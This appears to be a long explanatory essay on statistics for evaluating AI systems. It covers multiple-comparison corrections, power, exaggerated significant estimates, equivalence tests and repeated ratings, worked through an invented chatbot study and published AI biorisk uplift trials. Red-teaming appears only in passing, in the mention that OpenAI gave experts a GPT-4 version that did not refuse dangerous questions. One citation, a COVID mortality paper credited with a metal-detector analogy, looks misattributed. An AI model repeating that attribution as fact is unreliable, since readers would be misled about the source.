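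Planning tests in advance does not remove the need to correct them. Frane finds no scientific basis for the exemption that many textbooks give planned tests. A team that plans twelve tests and will announce success if any of them is significant has the same 46 percent chance of a false positive as a team that runs twelve unplanned tests. Naming a primary outcome avoids this problem because only one test can then produce the main claim.

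The team can test other measures without losing power on the primary one by fixing their order in advance. It tests "felt understood" at 0.05. If that is significant, it tests satisfaction at 0.05, then trust, and continues down the list until a result is not significant. The familywise error rate stays at 5 percent because the team can make a false positive only if it makes one on the first measure in the list that restating does not affect, and that test has a 5 percent false positive rate. In the invented study, "felt understood" and satisfaction are significant, but trust is not (p = 0.19). If the team had put warmth after trust, it could not have called warmth significant, even with a p-value of 0.002.

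### OpenAI's study of 100 people

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) did not clearly name one measure in advance, and its result depended on which tests were corrected together. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students to find out whether access to GPT-4 helps people with research tasks relevant to biological misuse. It randomly gave half of each cohort only the internet and the other half the internet and GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 received a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the cohorts differed in more than their training.

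Each participant completed five written tasks. An outside specialist scored every answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which answers came from participants with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult it was. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts give 50 comparisons.

On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI tested the measures separately for each task and cohort with one-sided t-tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. No difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. The page does not give the corrected threshold, but it was 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 if all 50 comparisons counted. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only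 total accuracy and therefore not corrected. This presumably refers to the experts' 0.88 points, although the footnote is attached to a sentence about both cohorts.

A threshold of 0.001 is very hard to reach with 25 people in each group. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true effect would have to be about 1.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for a single test at 0.05. OpenAI itself says that the study could detect only very large effects. The measures that had little to do with danger also made the test of accuracy stricter, which is the effect Perneger objected to. If OpenAI had not asked participants how difficult they found the tasks, there would have been 40 comparisons and a threshold of 0.00125.

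Several smaller families would be reasonable:

| Family | Number of tests | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every measure, task and cohort | 50 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy for every task and cohort | 10 | 0.005 |
| Total accuracy in each cohort | 2 | 0.025 |
| Total accuracy among experts | 1 | 0.05 |

The footnote shows only that total accuracy passes in the last row. Readers would need its p-value, which OpenAI does not give, to know whether it also passes at 0.025 or 0.005. Walsh (2024), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that the results would have been significant without the correction. That claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

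### Gary Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued soon afterwards that OpenAI should not have used the correction at all. According to Marcus, Bonferroni is for studies in which researchers try many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis. He argued that OpenAI had an obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a simple t-test on the combined accuracy scores. Marcus calls the result the opposite of p-hacking, because a needless correction made an effect that readers should regard as significant look non-significant.

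The first half of this argument is convincing. Nobody needed to know whether GPT-4 affected at least one of 50 combinations of measure, task and cohort. Combining the five tasks also makes statistical sense, since a person's average over five tasks measures accuracy more reliably than a single score.

But Marcus identified the obvious test after seeing the results, and OpenAI's page mentions no primary outcome. Before the study, other plausible choices would have been total completeness, accuracy among students (who better represent people without expertise), and accuracy in both cohorts together. If the students had improved and the experts had not, a critic could just as easily have called the students' accuracy the obvious test. A threshold between 0.005 and 0.025 would allow for this flexibility, and the p-value might or might not be below it.

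Marcus also counts the tasks on which the group with GPT-4 did better. OpenAI compared how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task, and among experts the GPT-4 group did better on all five. Five coin flips all come up tails only once in 32 times, or 3.1 percent, so Marcus considers the result significant "even by that crude measure".

The calculation treats the five tasks as independent, although the same 50 experts did all of them. If the GPT-4 group happens to include a few stronger experts, it will tend to do better on every task. The table shows the GPT-4 group's chance of leading on all five average scores if GPT-4 has no effect, for different correlations between a person's scores on any two tasks.

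| Correlation between tasks | Chance of a lead on all five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% |

OpenAI does not report these correlations, but zero is implausible because some biologists are better at such tasks than others. The figures for people who pass a threshold would differ somewhat but have the same problem. Marcus also had two cohorts to choose from, so even if all tasks were independent, the chance that at least one cohort would show five leads would be 6.2 percent.

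The same applies to a colleague's remark, quoted by Marcus, that nine of ten comparisons went in the same direction and that a combined test "would almost certainly" give a "massively significant" result. The colleague had not run the test. Marcus also points out that on one task, experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach the threshold, with four of 25 succeeding compared with one of 25 without it. An exact one-sided test of these numbers gives p = 0.17, even without correcting for the selection of this task from ten comparisons.

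Marcus is right that OpenAI's study gives little reason for comfort, and that the experts' result deserved a follow-up with a larger group and "a single preregistered test", meaning one the researchers publicly record in advance. The data show a possible improvement of 0.88 points but do not establish it, and OpenAI did not report the uncertainty of that estimate.

### When a missed effect costs more

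OpenAI gives its own reason for caution about the non-significant result. Most statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but in a test that should warn of danger, a false negative may do much more harm because people will rely on a warning system that has failed. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* uses the example of an airport metal detector, which should sound too often rather than miss a weapon.

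To calculate the trade-off, suppose a company tests one measure with 25 people in each group, and GPT-4 either has no effect on that measure or improves it by half a standard deviation.

| Threshold | False alarm if there is no effect | Miss if there is an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 46% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 92% |

If an effect is as likely as not, the stricter threshold has lower expected harm only if a false alarm is more than about nine times as bad as a miss. If the probability of an effect is 10 percent, the stricter threshold is still slightly worse when the two errors are equally bad. It is hard to think of a safety study in which a false alarm, which might lead to a second study or a delayed release, would be nine times as bad as missing a real danger.

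This supports a looser alpha for a measure the researchers have already chosen, but it doesn't justify ignoring the number of tests. With 50 tests at 0.05 and no real effects, OpenAI would expect 2.5 false positives per study, and people would soon ignore the alarm. Researchers who think misses are worse than false positives should state a higher alpha before the study, such as 0.10 or 0.20 for the primary outcome, because choosing alpha afterwards would let them justify almost any result. Aisbett (2024), in *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels*, argues for testing one hypothesis at several levels instead of searching for a single best one. Readers who weigh the costs differently could then each use the level that suits them.

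Frane recommends a larger sample to avoid missing effects, but this was difficult for OpenAI. Everyone who took part learned something about a dangerous subject, so the company deliberately kept the number of participants low. Frane also recommends that researchers with small samples refrain from firm claims until a more powerful study has confirmed the trend. This would rule out both Marcus's claim of a significant effect and the reassuring claim in OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". The study could detect only very large effects, so a non-significant result from it cannot show that the uplift is at most mild.

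Corrections are considered cautious because scientists usually gain from significant results. An AI company that tests its own product for dangers gains from non-significant ones, so a very strict correction favours the company. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose Bonferroni for this reason, and it published the footnote on which critics based their best argument. But a company in this position has a particular reason to show outsiders, before the results come in, which tests it will correct together.

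### A trial with one primary outcome

In a later study of a similar question, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) decided which tests to correct together before the trial began. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, which was run by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five practical biology tasks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

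The preregistered primary outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) succeeded, with a one-sided p-value of 0.759. The team registered its first plan before the trial. Before learning who was in which group, it registered a detailed analysis plan that replaced the original test with one suited to small counts. It therefore could not have chosen the measure or the test to get this result.

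By requiring three successes from each person, the team reduced three tests to one, but this also made success rare and the result uninformative. The team had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without language models and 40.4 percent with them, but only nine of 153 people succeeded. The confidence interval for the risk ratio, the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

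The secondary outcomes were success on each of four tasks. Hong and colleagues did not correct these tests, because each task reflected a distinct skill and they considered a correction overly conservative. Rubin makes this argument about claims that each rest on a single test. The largest difference was on a task that 68.8 percent of people completed with language models and 55.3 percent without them (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). With a Bonferroni correction for four tasks, 0.025 would become 0.10. People with language models also completed this task about six days sooner (p = 0.02), but that was one of five exploratory comparisons of speed.

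Hong and colleagues report all these results together and label them secondary or exploratory, which is how Goeman says researchers may present uncorrected tests. In their discussion, however, they write that language models "did improve" performance on this task. They had picked this task from four because of its result, so a correction for four tests would be appropriate for that claim, and the result would not be significant after it.

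### Partial pooling

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together with a hierarchical model. Such a model estimates both the effect for each task and how much the effects vary between tasks, and it pulls each task's estimate towards the average. This is called partial pooling because it lies between treating the tasks as unrelated and treating them as identical.

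The invented study can illustrate how it works. If all twelve ratings have the same standard deviation, the p-values in the previous section correspond to differences from 0.09 points for competence to 1.17 for warmth, with an average of 0.62. The variance of the twelve differences is 0.130. Even if restating affected all ratings equally, chance would produce some variance, about 0.065 if every pair of ratings correlates at 0.5. Chance can therefore account for half of the variance, and the model moves every difference halfway towards the average:

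| Rating | Observed difference | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| Felt understood | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Competence | 0.09 | 0.36 |

A correction keeps the estimates the same but requires stronger evidence to call any of them significant. Partial pooling changes the estimates themselves, especially the extreme ones, which are the most likely to be partly due to chance. If "felt understood" stood out among eleven ratings with no difference, the average would be close to zero and the model would greatly reduce the 0.80 estimate. This is why Gelman, Hill and Yajima argued, in a 2012 article that MPOG cites, that researchers who use such models usually don't need to worry about multiple comparisons.

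Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the researchers had no reason to expect a larger effect on one measure than on another. The invented team did have such a reason, because its hypothesis was specifically about "felt understood". Partial pooling also cannot remove luck that affects all measures at once. If generous raters happen to end up in the restating group, the average of 0.62 is too high, and the model will pull the estimates for all measures towards it.

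Hong and colleagues estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 percent credible interval, which contains the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any positive effect was 85.5 percent. This is mild evidence of a benefit. The result is useful mainly because it makes very large benefits unlikely for novices using the language models of mid-2025, which are long out of date.

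The results for the core sequence show how much the hierarchical model relies on data from other tasks. The observed risk ratio was 0.79, slightly in favour of the group without language models. The model, which also drew on tasks that many more people completed, estimated 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate may well be closer to the truth than a ratio based on nine successes, but it depends on the assumption that the tasks have related effects. After seeing the data, the team chose this model from four candidates by comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The other three gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

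Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, more people completed the step with language models than without. By Marcus's coin-flip reasoning, such a result would occur by chance about five times in a million. But the steps were not independent, because the same people attempted all of them and nobody could complete a later step in a task without completing the earlier ones. The team instead fitted a separate model for each task to how far people had progressed. The estimated probabilities of a benefit were between 80.9 and 96.4 percent, which is much weaker evidence than the coin-flip calculation suggests.

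### Separate families for separate questions

Some studies have too many questions for a single primary outcome. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), Ju and Aral randomly assigned AI agents different personality instructions, such as to be more or less conscientious. The agents then designed advertisements with 1,258 people, and another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements on 7-point scales. Five human traits and five AI traits give 25 pairings for each outcome. If no pairing mattered, 25 uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce 1.25 false positives on average.

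Ju and Aral grouped the tests into separate families for advertisement quality, teamwork and productivity, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each. They preferred it to Bonferroni because they could tolerate a few false positives among the pairings. After correction, several pairings remained significant for quality but none for teamwork. The largest effect on quality was for extraverted people with a conscientious AI, whose advertisements scored 0.39 standard deviations lower.

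This is a sensible compromise between one family for the whole paper and no families at all. A reader who wants to know which pairings make better advertisements has no reason to accept a stricter test because the researchers also asked about teamwork. Keeping the families separate also stopped the many significant results for quality from loosening the threshold for the teamwork pairings, whereas the eight irrelevant questions in the previous section did loosen the threshold for "felt understood".

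## What small samples can and cannot show

The invented team knew before recruiting anyone that it would have 30 people in each group, so it could have calculated in advance that it was likely to detect only large differences.

### The power of a study with sixty people

A power calculation needs a guess at the true difference. The team should not use the 0.8 points it observed, because replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The observed difference is 0.57 standard deviations, so about half of that, 0.3 standard deviations or 0.42 points, is a reasonable guess.

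With a standard error of 0.361 points, a true difference of 0.42 points gives a t of about 1.16 on average. For significance, t has to reach 2.00, and sampling error raises it that far in about 21 percent of studies. With the Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, t has to reach 2.98, and the share of studies that detect the difference (the power) falls to about 4 percent.

| True difference | Power with 30 per group | The same, with Bonferroni | People per group for 80% power | The same, with Bonferroni |
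|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD (0.28 points) | 12% | 2% | 394 | 689 |
| 0.3 SD (0.42 points) | 21% | 4% | 176 | 308 |
| 0.5 SD (0.70 points) | 48% | 16% | 64 | 112 |
| 0.8 SD (1.12 points) | 86% | 55% | 26 | 45 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

Low power also makes a significant result weaker evidence of a real difference. With 30 people per group, the chance of a significant result is 21 percent if the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations and 5 percent if there is no difference, so it is only about four times as likely when the difference is real. With 176 per group, it would be 16 times as likely.

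Researchers can justify almost any sample size because the calculation depends so heavily on the effect size they assume. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, point out that requiring a power analysis gives researchers a strong motive to assume a large effect. They add that both usual ways of choosing an effect size can overstate it, since an estimate from an earlier small study is probably inflated and the smallest difference that would matter in practice may be larger than the true one. The second criticism seems less serious, since a team loses little by missing a difference it would not care about.

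*Interactive Reasoning* (2025), which tested a tool for inspecting and steering a language model's reasoning, assumed an effect of 0.8 standard deviations and chose a sample of 16 people. It calls this a medium effect, but by the usual convention 0.8 is large and 0.5 is medium. Suppose each person tries both systems and the effect is measured in standard deviations of the difference between a person's two scores. A sample of 16 is then enough to detect an effect of 0.8, but it gives only about 46 percent power to detect an effect of 0.5.

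Some researchers calculate power after the study, using the difference they observed. For the invented team's 0.8 points this gives 59 percent, but that figure is only the p-value in another form. Any result with p = 0.05, for example, gives a power of about 50 percent. Gelman and Carlin note that this method also overstates power when results are significant, because significant estimates tend to be too large.

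### Why significant estimates are too large

With 30 people per group, the smallest difference that can be significant is 2.00 × 0.361 = 0.72 points, or 0.52 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.42 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 1.7 times the true value, and the average one will be 2.2 times the true value, at about 0.9 points. The 0.8 points that the team observed would therefore be an ordinary result even if the true difference were only about half that size.

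Gelman and Carlin call such exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude. A type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign. To calculate how often and how badly a design goes wrong, they assume a true difference, imagine repeating the study many times and keep only the significant results. The share of these with the wrong sign is the type S error rate. Their average size divided by the true difference is the exaggeration ratio. For the invented study, the figures are roughly these:

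| True difference | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 6.1 | 14% |
| 0.2 SD | 3.1 | 3% |
| 0.3 SD | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 SD | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 SD | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

In a small study, getting the direction of an effect wrong is a serious risk only when the true effect is tiny, but overestimating its size is a problem even for moderate effects.

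Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2007 study of 2,972 people whose attractiveness was rated from 1 to 5. Among the most attractive parents, 56 percent of first-born children were girls, compared with 48 percent among the other parents (p = 0.015). Most known influences on the sex ratio shift it by about one percentage point. If the true difference were one percentage point, a significant result in this study would have a 19 percent chance of being in the wrong direction and would overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

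Stricter thresholds make the exaggeration worse. With the Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, the smallest significant difference in the invented study rises from 0.72 to 1.08 points. If the true effect on warmth is 0.42 points, any significant estimate of it will be at least 2.6 times too large. Warmth was the only rating that passed Bonferroni, with an observed difference of 1.17 points. Passing makes it more credible that restating affects warmth at all, but the true effect is probably smaller than 1.17 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which would exaggerate effects almost as much because it requires a difference of at least 1.05 points.

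Estimates from small studies become exaggerated when journals or readers pick out the significant results, or when researchers highlight them in abstracts. If teams running sixty-person studies published every result, significant or not, their estimates would be right on average.

Researchers disagree about how useful the two new error types are. Lakens (2025), in the blog post *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, calls the type S error incoherent because it differs from an ordinary false positive in a one-sided test only by excluding a true effect of exactly zero. To address exaggeration, Lakens would rather teach the critical effect size, the smallest observed difference that reaches significance (0.72 points here). *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the article behind the post, still gives the two concepts a role in teaching and in discussing studies that fell short of good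 practice. In a reply on Lakens's blog, Gelman continues to recommend them for regular use, but reports rarely needing them in applied work because that work rarely involves selecting results by significance.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. The critical effect size has the advantage that any reader can calculate it without guessing the true effect. But a critical effect size of 0.72 points is worrying only to a reader who suspects that the true difference is smaller, and that suspicion is already the kind of guess that Gelman and Carlin ask for.

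### What a non-significant result rules out

For competence, the invented team found a difference of only 0.09 points (p = 0.81), with a 95 percent interval from −0.63 to 0.81 points. The data are compatible with an effect on competence as large as the one the team observed on "felt understood", so they do not show that restating has no effect on how competent the chatbot seems.

Psychologists often make this mistake. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals. It estimates that 76 to 85 percent of articles that discuss a non-significant result treat it as showing no effect. This count includes soft wording, such as "the groups were similar", and when an article contained several statements, the coders chose the one they found most revealing, which was often the mistaken one. A stricter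 count, limited to explicit claims about people in general, still gives 54 to 62 percent. Only 4 to 8 percent of articles discussed the possibility that the effect exists and the study missed it.

To argue that an effect is absent, the team must first decide how small a difference would be too small to matter. None of the 599 articles did this. Suppose the team decides, before seeing any ratings, that no developer would care about a difference of less than half a point. It can then run an equivalence test, which reverses the usual roles. The null hypothesis is now that the true difference is at least 0.5 points in one direction or the other, and the team tries to reject it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends doing this with two one-sided tests:

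1. Against a true difference of −0.5: t = (0.09 + 0.5) / 0.361 = 1.63
2. Against a true difference of +0.5: t = (0.09 − 0.5) / 0.361 = −1.14

With 58 degrees of freedom, the first t must be at least 1.67 and the second at most −1.67. Neither t meets its threshold (p = 0.054 and p = 0.13), so the team cannot claim that the chatbots are equivalent in competence. A quicker way to reach the same answer is to check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. Here it runs from −0.51 to 0.69, which crosses both limits.

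With a standard deviation of 1.4, the team could not have passed this test whatever difference they observed. The 90 percent interval extends 0.60 points on each side of the observed difference, so it would go outside the range even if the two sample means were identical. To have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true difference is zero, the team would need about 135 people in each group.

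A result from a large study can be statistically significant and also pass the equivalence test. In the first section's example with 3,000 people per group, a difference of 0.08 points had a p-value of about 0.03. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14, so the effect is probably real but too small to matter to this team.

Lakens applies the procedure to a study with 21 people per group, in which people who had been exposed to organic food judged others' morals more harshly, by 0.81 standard deviations. A replication with groups of 95 and 89 people found means of 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without it on a 7-point scale. The replicators set their limit at 0.48 standard deviations, the effect that the original study had 33 percent power to detect. Lakens converts this to 0.384 points, although 0.48 times the standard deviation of 0.894 is 0.43. The error makes the test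 stricter, but the result is still significant (p = 0.004). The replication can therefore rule out an effect of that size, which is much more informative than a second non-significant result.

If a team has no idea which differences matter, Lakens suggests setting the limit of the equivalence test at the smallest effect the team has enough power to detect with the participants it can recruit. This is a poor rule for small rating studies. With 30 people per group, the limit would be about 1.1 points, so the team could dismiss as negligible a difference larger than the 0.8 points it wants to publish as a finding.

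Repeating a small study does not solve the problem either. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises replication projects that counted a null result as successfully replicated when both studies were non-significant. Researchers can virtually always achieve this by keeping their samples small enough. Small samples do not give them this advantage in an equivalence test. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends likelihood ratios or Bayes factors for researchers who want evidence that an effect is exactly zero and not merely negligible. Both methods compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

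Some recent AI studies handle null results with care. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* found no strong preference among versions of its language models and concluded that the differences are probably subtle and hard to measure. That is about as strong a conclusion as 50 people per model can support. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested whether conversations with language models shift people's values, with 50 people in each of four conditions. It reports the smallest effect it had 80 percent power to detect beside every null result. For a simple comparison of two groups of 50, that effect is about 0.57 standard deviations.

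Reporting the smallest detectable effect is a good habit, but reporting a confidence interval is better. The smallest detectable effect depends only on the study's design, so it is the same whether the observed difference is zero or just short of significance. A confidence interval shows that these two results rule out different effect sizes. An interval would also have helped readers of OpenAI's study of 100 people.

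### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

In the invented study, restating had a significant effect on empathy (p = 0.0044) but not on trust (p = 0.19). An abstract might report that restating makes a chatbot seem more empathic but not more trustworthy. Readers will take this to mean that the two effects differ, which the team has not tested.

Restating raised empathy by 1.07 points and trust by 0.48, so the gap is 0.59 points. To test it, the team should subtract each person's trust rating from the same person's empathy rating, and compare the sixty results between the two groups with an ordinary t-test. Statisticians call this a test of the interaction. Its outcome depends on how strongly the two ratings correlate within each group:

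| Correlation between empathy and trust | Standard error of the gap | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

If the two ratings correlate strongly, they share most of their chance variation, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. The separate p-values of 0.0044 and 0.19 are the same in all three rows, so they can't show whether the effects differ. The test also assumes that a point of empathy is equivalent to a point of trust, which the team would have to defend.

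The study by Cox and colleagues can be misread in the same way. The chatbot's displayed "thinking" had a significant effect on warmth and no significant effect on competence, but this doesn't show that it affects warmth more than competence.

When the two effects come from different people, calculating the standard error of their difference doesn't require a correlation. *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of two experiments with estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is far from significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. A team that finds an effect among younger users but not among older ones should do this calculation before explaining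 why older users are different.

*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that even results as far apart as p = 0.005 and p = 0.2 may not reflect a real difference. If they come from two identical experiments with effects in the same direction, the estimates are only 1.53 standard errors apart, and the standard error of the difference between them is 1.41 times that of each estimate. A difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

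### Sample sizes in published studies

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), the best-known survey of statistical power in language research, collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. Each compared a new model with the best older one on a Likert-type rating. In 69 percent of the experiments, people rated 100 texts or fewer, and in 57 percent each text got three ratings. The papers did not give the number of raters for 28 percent of the experiments.

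The most common design therefore had three raters and 100 texts. A formula like the one for the invented study would overstate its power, because 300 ratings from three people are not 300 independent observations. Card and colleagues used simulation instead, in a way that works for almost any design:

1. Assume a true difference between the models, and assume how much raters and texts vary.
2. Generate a set of artificial ratings from these assumptions.
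3. Run the planned significance test on them.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the result is significant in the right direction.

The variation used in these power estimates came from several large datasets with many ratings per text. With the high variation that most of these datasets showed, the common design had less than 80 percent power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.2 points on a 7-point item. Even with low variation, it could not reliably detect a difference of 0.05, or 0.3 points on a 7-point item. Detecting a difference that small would require at least ten ratings for each of the 100 texts.

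Real differences between systems are often smaller than 1.2 points. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, estimated twelve differences between systems from existing rating data, and nine were smaller than three quarters of a typical step between neighbouring answers. With 100 texts and three ratings each, the usual analysis had less than 80 percent power to detect a difference of that size, except where raters and texts varied little.

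Card and colleagues also checked whether smaller experiments reported larger effects, as they would if researchers published mainly significant results. The correlation was slightly negative and not significant (p = 0.32). They rightly drew no firm conclusion, since this null result doesn't show that publication bias is absent.

Researchers had been advised to run a power analysis before collecting ratings, but such analyses were still very rare in the conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues reviewed.

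Researchers often lack the numbers they need to plan a better study. A power calculation requires an estimate of how noisy the ratings will be, and agreement between annotators is one of the few published clues to that noise. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often reported how much material people had annotated but often omitted agreement, especially when the task was to evaluate a model. Reporting improved over the period. The extraction is imprecise, but it matched the final human labels about as well as human coders matched each other.

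Studies in which people use a system rather than just rate its texts are also small. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people record and understand their feelings, a subject close to the invented study's. Of these, 27 had 25 or fewer participants, and only seven had more than 50.

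If 25 people are split into two groups, the power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations is about 22 percent. If everyone tries both versions and the two scores correlate at 0.5, the power rises to about 67 percent, because each person serves as their own comparison. But some of these studies had other aims. In one, 25 people used a journaling tool for four weeks and described in interviews how it helped them find meaning in their experiences. Interviews with 25 people can uncover problems and uses that nobody had thought of, and statistical power matters only when the researchers average the ratings and report that one version scored higher.

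## What counts as one observation

A team that can't recruit more people can ask each person for more ratings. Suppose the invented team repeats its study with ten messages instead of one. Each group again has 30 people, and each person rates "felt understood" for ten replies from one chatbot, giving 300 ratings per group. The restating chatbot's ratings are 0.3 points higher on average, and the standard deviation is again 1.4.

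If the team puts all 600 ratings into a t-test, the standard error is 1.4 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.114 points, which gives t = 2.62 and p = 0.009. If it first averages each person's ten ratings and compares 30 averages with 30 others, it could easily get p = 0.18. The ratings and the difference are the same in both analyses, but the second uses a different unit of analysis, which is whatever the team counts as one independent observation.

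The first analysis is wrong because some people give high marks to everything. If someone has rated nine replies a 6, their tenth rating will probably be high too, so it adds little information.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from stable differences between people. It equals the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If the ICC is 0, ten ratings from one person are as informative as ten ratings from ten people. If it is 1, each person gives the same rating every time, so ratings after the first add no information.

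Suppose each rating has variance σ². The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus a contribution from every pair, so for m ratings by one person it is mσ² + m(m − 1) × ICC × σ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the person's average:

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

With independent ratings, the variance would be σ²/m. The expression in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the dependence increases the variance. With ten ratings per person and an ICC of 0.3, it is

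1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 300 ratings in each group therefore carry as much information as 81 independent ones (300 / 3.7). The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, from 0.114 to 0.220 points, so the p-value rises to 0.18. If the two chatbots had identical effects, a t-test on all 600 ratings would be significant in about 31 percent of studies instead of 5 percent.

| Ratings per person | Ratings from 30 people | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
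|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.2 | 68 |
| 10 | 300 | 3.7 | 81 |
| 20 | 600 | 6.7 | 90 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30.7 | 98 |

Extra ratings from the same people soon add little information. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.3, thirty people can never provide more information than 30 / 0.3 = 100 independent ratings, however many ratings each person gives.

An ICC of 0.3 is realistic. In Si and colleagues' analysis of reviews of human and AI research ideas, stable differences between reviewers accounted for about a fifth to a third of the variance, depending on the measure. For novelty, differences between reviewers accounted for about twice as much variance as differences between ideas (0.80 against 0.41).

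The formula applies when all of a person's ratings belong to the same group. If each of the sixty people instead rated five replies from each chatbot, generous raters would raise both averages equally. The standard error would fall to about 0.10 points if everyone reacted to restating in the same way, and a t-test that treated the 600 ratings as independent would slightly overestimate the uncertainty. However, people who see both chatbots may notice what the team changed.

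### Prompts are a sample too

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark made a similar argument about words. Language researchers tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about language in general, although their statistics allowed only for differences between people. Wolsiefer and colleagues, in an article on tests of implicit attitudes, wrote that such results extend to new people only if those people see exactly the same stimuli. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) found the same problem in experiments that use a few photographs to represent a whole group of people.

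Wells and Windschitl (1999) argue that researchers need several examples of a category whenever the examples may differ. The original invented study has only one message and one reply per chatbot. However many people rate these two replies, the team learns only which one they prefer. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, an article on brain imaging, points out that most researchers would object to comparing five highly variable people with five others, yet many compare stimuli this way.

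Suppose restating makes no difference on average across all the messages users might send. It helps with some messages and is annoying with others, and its effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 points from message to message. The table shows how often the team would still find a significant difference if it correctly averaged each person's ratings but ignored the differences between messages.

| Messages in the study | 30 people per group | 3,000 people per group |
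|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 89% |
| 10 | 11% | 79% |
| 100 | 6% | 47% |

Adding more people to the study makes the problem worse, because it then measures the effect for its own messages very precisely. That effect is real, but the team would be wrong to generalise it to other messages.

Language models can also give different replies to the same message. With only one reply per message, the team can't tell an unusually good reply from a message for which restating works well. Adding messages averages out the variation between messages and between replies, so a team with limited resources should usually add messages before collecting more replies to each one.

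Sometimes the prompts in a study are the only ones that matter. A company whose chatbot answers a fixed list of twenty questions can test those twenty and ignore how the results would extend to other questions.

Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the argument to tasks and research sites. Yarkoni writes that psychologists usually allow for differences between people but not for other things they clearly want to generalise over. This can greatly increase false positives and leads to sweeping claims that have little to do with the numbers behind them.

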